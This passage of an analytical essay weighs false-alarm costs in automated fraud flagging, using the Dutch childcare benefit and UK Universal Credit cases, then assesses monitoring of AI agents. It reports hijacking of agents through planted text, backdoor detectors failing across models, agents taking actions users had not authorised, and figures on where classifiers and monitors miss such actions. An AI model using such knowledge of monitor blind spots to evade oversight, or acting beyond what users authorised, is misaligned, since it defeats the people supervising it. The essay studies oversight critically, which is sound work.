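With a loss of 2,000 euros and a review cost of 20 euros, the old line was 1 per cent. If a delay costs an honest customer 100 euros, the line rises to 5.7 per cent. If a suspended benefit costs a family 500 euros in loan interest and late fees, it rises to about 21 per cent. An organisation that ignores h will flag many people it should leave alone, and it will not notice the mistake because the cost never appears in its accounts.

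The right value of h depends on what happens during the review. Paying the benefit while an official checks the claim reduces the harm, but the authority may then have to recover money from someone who has already spent it.

### The Dutch childcare benefit

From 2013, the Dutch Tax Administration used a risk classification model to help select childcare benefit applications for review. The model learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials examined those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They therefore did not know what in particular to check and could not tell if the high score had a bad basis.

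One of the factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Tax Administration argued that nationality was relevant to entitlement, since foreigners qualify only if they live in the country lawfully. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument in 2020, because the administration could have checked lawful residence without using nationality in this way. The authority found the processing unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 fined the administration 2.75 million euros for this and other misuse of nationality data.

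The administration stopped payments to parents under suspicion and demanded documents from them. Parents who could not prove part of their childcare costs often had to repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2022, the government acknowledged institutional racism in the Tax Administration.

The model was only one cause. Many families lost their benefits after investigations into childcare agencies, which did not depend on the risk score. The rule that a family could lose everything over a small mistake came from how officials and, until 2019, the highest administrative court interpreted the law. A better model would not have changed that rule. The rule made each false alarm far more harmful, so h was very large, yet the system's designers seem to have given it little weight.

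The officials' review also shows why the contents of a referral matter. The administration could correctly state that a person had looked at every application the model selected. Under the SCHUFA judgment, a court would now have to ask how strongly that person relied on the score. If a high score comes without a reason, the official must either start the review without knowing what to look for or presume that something is wrong.

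### Universal Credit advances in the UK

People who apply for Universal Credit, the UK's main benefit for those on low incomes or out of work, usually wait five weeks for their first payment. They can ask for an advance, which they repay from later payments. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to flag requests for advances that may be fraudulent, and a member of staff decides each flagged request.

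In February 2024 the department analysed the model for fairness. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request, and the *Guardian* reported the results that December. The analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department had blacked out which groups fared worse, arguing that fraudsters could use the details. The department had not analysed race, sex, religion, sexual orientation or pregnancy.

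The department nevertheless concluded that the model raised no immediate concerns about discrimination. It pointed out that a person always makes the final decision, and considered the model reasonable and proportionate given that fraud and error in benefits cost an estimated 8 billion pounds a year. The Public Law Project called the department's approach "hurt first, fix later" and objected that it was using the system before it properly understood the risk of harm.

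Having a person make the final decision is a reasonable answer to concerns about wrongful refusals, provided that staff judge the flagged requests well, but it does not address delay. People ask for an advance because they cannot wait, so an honest applicant whose request goes to the back of a queue has already been harmed by the time a member of staff approves it. A statistically significant disparity between groups may be small, since even slight differences become significant when a department handles hundreds of thousands of requests. To judge whether the model is fair, outsiders would need to know what share of honest applicants it flags in each group and how long those applicants wait.

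The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 has since extended the use of flags. It allows the department to require banks to search for accounts that receive certain benefits and seem to break eligibility rules, for example by holding more than the £16,000 in savings that Universal Credit allows. The search uses stated limits instead of a learned norm, so a claimant can at least find out which rule set off the flag. The government has said that a flag will not count as proof of wrongdoing and that staff will decide how to respond. The Act also provides for an independent review of how the department uses the power.

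## Can AI agents be supervised this way?

Developers of AI agents already supervise them by exception. An automated check clears most of an agent's actions, and a person sees only some of the rest. But the checks developers describe mostly compare an action with fixed rules and the user's request, not with a norm learned from the agent's past behaviour. Learned norms for agents exist mainly in research papers, and in the most thorough independent test, most flags would have been false alarms.

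### More actions than anyone can approve

An agent works by calling tools, such as a mail program, a database or a command line. According to *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), one agent can produce dozens of log records within seconds, and hundreds of agents may run at once. Nobody can read the records that fast. An agent can instead ask for approval before each action, which is management by consent. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, worked this way by default until August 2026.

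Claude Code users accept 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The high acceptance rate could simply mean that most requests are harmless. To find out, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

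This result fits the laboratory research on rare targets, but the testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Anthropic also published the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised detection from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

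Cost is another reason to ask people less often. The estimate mentioned earlier, that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of a bank agent's variable running costs, comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. Model usage fees make up another 20 to 25 per cent. The estimate excludes fixed costs, such as infrastructure and maintenance staff, and McKinsey doesn't publish the data behind it. For agents that help to sign up new bank customers, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs. If oversight costs are proportional to the number of reviews, halving the reviews would cut variable costs by more than a third, whether or not the agent had become safer.

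### What Anthropic's usage study shows

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

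Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor the agent and step in when needed, and that requiring approval for every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The figures show a change in how people supervise, but they don't measure how well people do it, which would require knowing how many harmful actions the agent attempted and how many of them users stopped. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

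Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. They are also the people who kept using the product, so some may have trusted it more from the start. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures as showing that experienced users grant much more freedom without intervening much more often. Anthropic warns that the pattern may not hold outside software development, because people can test software before releasing it.

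The study also covers agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement was visible in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. A language model classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so both figures are upper limits.

Claude Code also refers cases to users on its own initiative. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. This is closer to deferral than to anomaly detection, and it offers no protection when the agent is confident but wrong.

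### Building a norm for an agent

A monitoring platform such as *BekchiAI* (2026) can record each call an agent makes to the language model, each tool call and its result, the web addresses visited, the agent's plan, any refused actions and the outcome. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the order of the agent's tool calls and their inputs and outputs. An operator can collect this data at the gateway between the agent and its tools, without seeing the agent's prompts or reasoning. Unlike mechanistic anomaly detection, neither system examines the model's internal computation.

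The bank would then summarise past sessions. In a typical session, the agent might open one customer's file, read between two and six payments, issue at most one refund and send one message. A session in which it opened 40 customers' files would fall outside this norm. The history could come from the same agent, other agents in the same role, or the staff who used to do the work. BekchiAI also compares the tools an agent planned to use with those it used. This comparison needs no history, but it will not flag a harmful action that was in the plan.

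How well outlier detection works depends on how a session is summarised. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a method that converts each step of a session into a list of numbers, averages the steps and applies standard outlier detectors, including an isolation forest. The F1 score stayed below 0.70 because averaging hides a single bad step. If one step in a session of 50 lies ten standard deviations from normal, it moves the average by only 0.2 standard deviations. Comparing the session with the user's task raised F1 to about 0.82. This version still ignored the order of the steps, so the final design processes them in sequence.

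The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates detectors that use explicit signals, such as the structure of a session, from monitors that interpret the session in light of its goal and safety requirements. Whether a refund of 300 euros is unusual does not establish whether it is what the customer asked for. A monitor can judge that only if it has access to the request.

The flag can go to a security analyst who reads the session afterwards, or to the user who started it. The analyst is more independent, while the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. The flag can also stop the agent automatically. *TrajAD* (2026) proposes checking the sequence at intervals and, if it looks abnormal, halting the agent before the next step.

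### Do the conditions hold?

AI agents often don't meet the conditions under which management by exception works well. A learned normal range works best when tasks recur and the agent stays the same. Comparing an agent with its peers requires that they don't all fail together, and referring an outlier to an analyst helps only if the analyst can act before the harm is done.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested how detectors perform when the agents' work changes. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in text it reads. The researchers trained simple detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as ordinary sessions, so they had more information than a detector that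 learns what is normal from ordinary sessions alone.

The detectors lost little accuracy on new tasks with familiar tools, but much more when the tools were new. When fewer than about half of the tool calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed, so a bank that had picked the best one in testing could end up with one of the worst. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on recorded sessions from another collection, AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo.

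False alarms were a bigger problem when attacks were rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 7.6 per cent when 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked, or about 12 false alarms for each correct one. Its threshold was low enough to flag 80 per cent of the attacks in the training data. If it caught the same share of new attacks, it would raise 16 correct flags and about 195 false ones in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings. If only one session in 1,000 were hijacked, about one flag in 250 would be correct. In the 11 published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test cases. Such high shares make precision look far better than it would be in use.

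A new model version can cause abrupt drift by making the history obsolete. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) reports on detectors that look for hidden malicious behaviour in an agent's actions. They were 92.7 per cent accurate on the language model they were trained on, but 49.2 per cent accurate on others, which is no better than guessing. Training on sessions from every model, with the model's identity as an extra feature, restored accuracy to 90.6 per cent.

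The paper recommends recording about 200 sessions for each model, which would take five days for an agent that handles 40 sessions a day. McKinsey writes that companies often have to adjust agents every couple of days, and at that pace the bank might never complete a history of the current version. Not every adjustment changes behaviour as much as a new model does, but operators may not know when the model has changed. In the small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by one model passed every check, then failed one the next day. That paper suggests the supplier may have changed the model without announcing it, though chance variation could also explain a single failure.

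*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its supplier releases a new model version, until the operator has built and tested a new norm. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the model version, logging it with each decision, and replaying recorded scenarios before accepting an update. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for such a replay:

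D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)],

where g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for request x, such as answering, declining, handing over to a person or acting. If the versions differ on 30 of 1,000 old refund requests, D is 3 per cent, and an analyst can read those 30. The measure misses changes within an outcome. If both versions grant a refund but the new one pays twice as much, D doesn't change.

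Comparing agents with each other cannot replace a record of their past behaviour. If a bank runs 500 copies of an agent on the same model, a fault in the model affects them all and shifts the median too, as with the shop tills, so 500 copies provide little more evidence of such a fault than one. The comparison can still reveal a single copy that has gone wrong because of something it read.

An analyst may also respond too late to prevent harm. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested score a session after it has ended, so their recall measures the share of hijackings they detect, not the harm they prevent. An agent that takes three actions a second takes 1,440 in the eight minutes an analyst might spend on one alert. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. At that rate, about a dozen of the 1,440 actions could not be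 undone.

### Narrow roles and fixed limits

The refund agent would avoid some of these problems because its role is narrow and it uses the same few tools every day. Abbasi and colleagues found that detectors worked well on new tasks as long as the tools were familiar. The agent's norm would still have to be rebuilt after a model change, and a refund of an ordinary amount to the wrong person would look normal. Many agents have wider roles. Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's data from other companies' agents were for software engineering, where one session may fix a spelling mistake and the next may reorganise a database.

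Fixed permissions don't depend on history at all. A bank can cap refunds at 100 euros and deny the agent access to any file except that of the customer who wrote in. This is bounded autonomy with limits that a person has chosen, and a new model version does not change them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that combines such limits with a language model's judgement:

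1. Tools that only read files run immediately, as do narrow types of action that the user has allowed in advance.
2. Changes to files inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A classifier checks everything else against more than 20 rules, such as a ban on mass deletion, and against the user's request. It makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, and reasons at length only about actions that the quick check has stopped.
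4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to a person.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
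|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but misses more unauthorised actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged it as one the user had agreed to. A learned norm would not help much here, because a user who authorises a deletion one day may not want the same deletion the next.

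At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent per action, a session with 100 harmless actions has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. The agent can usually recover by trying something else, so few of these alarms reach the user. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its similar mode interrupt the user at least once. Because a monitor that flagged nothing would never interrupt the user, this figure measures convenience rather than detection.

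### What outside tests found

Anthropic paid two outside organisations to test its monitoring. Apollo Research, a British safety company, created artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, though Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several models through text or web pages they read. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without the monitor was 0.09 per cent, so there was almost nothing for the monitor to stop. The test is more informative about OpenAI's competing agent, where attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 6 per cent with automatic review. OpenAI has since updated that review.

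Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. It reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo without any training on agents' past sessions, while the detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance. But with a freely available language model and the monitor's own decision rule, precision would be only 9.6 per cent if 2 per cent of sessions were hijacked. Checking actions against the request therefore works better on unfamiliar tasks, but when attacks are rare it still produces many false alarms for each attack it detects. The researchers ran the monitor on finished sessions, without the other protections its developers combine it with.

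Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and the comparison excludes harm in unflagged sessions. Anthropic nevertheless began making auto mode the default in August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

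### Suspension pending review

A monitor that pauses the agent gives a person time to check its work, as the bank's hold does with a payment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor for a model that works alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not revealed, and it withdrew access. It then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would approve. If the agent seems to be crossing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

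OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier cases. It reports that they caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gives no rate for misses or false alarms. It had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since restoring access, though it might not have noticed a breach that the monitor missed. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt less. Without published rates, outsiders cannot tell whether that adjustment let more harmful actions through.

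One drawback of sending alerts to the user is that the user wants the job finished. People who approve 97 per cent of requests may also approve most alerts, although they might pay more attention to a rare alert than to the hundredth routine request. A company could instead send alerts to somebody outside the project, who would be less eager to continue but would need longer to understand the work.

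When precision is low, suspending every flagged session mostly interrupts harmless work. In the example of 1,000 sessions, it would stop about 195 harmless ones to catch 16 hijackings. An operator could instead suspend the agent only before actions that cannot be undone, and review other flags later. If 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a session of 100 actions would need less than one approval on average, so a person might have time to consider each one properly. The operator would still have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, including actions such as opening a customer's file, which changes nothing in the bank's records but could lead to a disclosure that cannot be undone.
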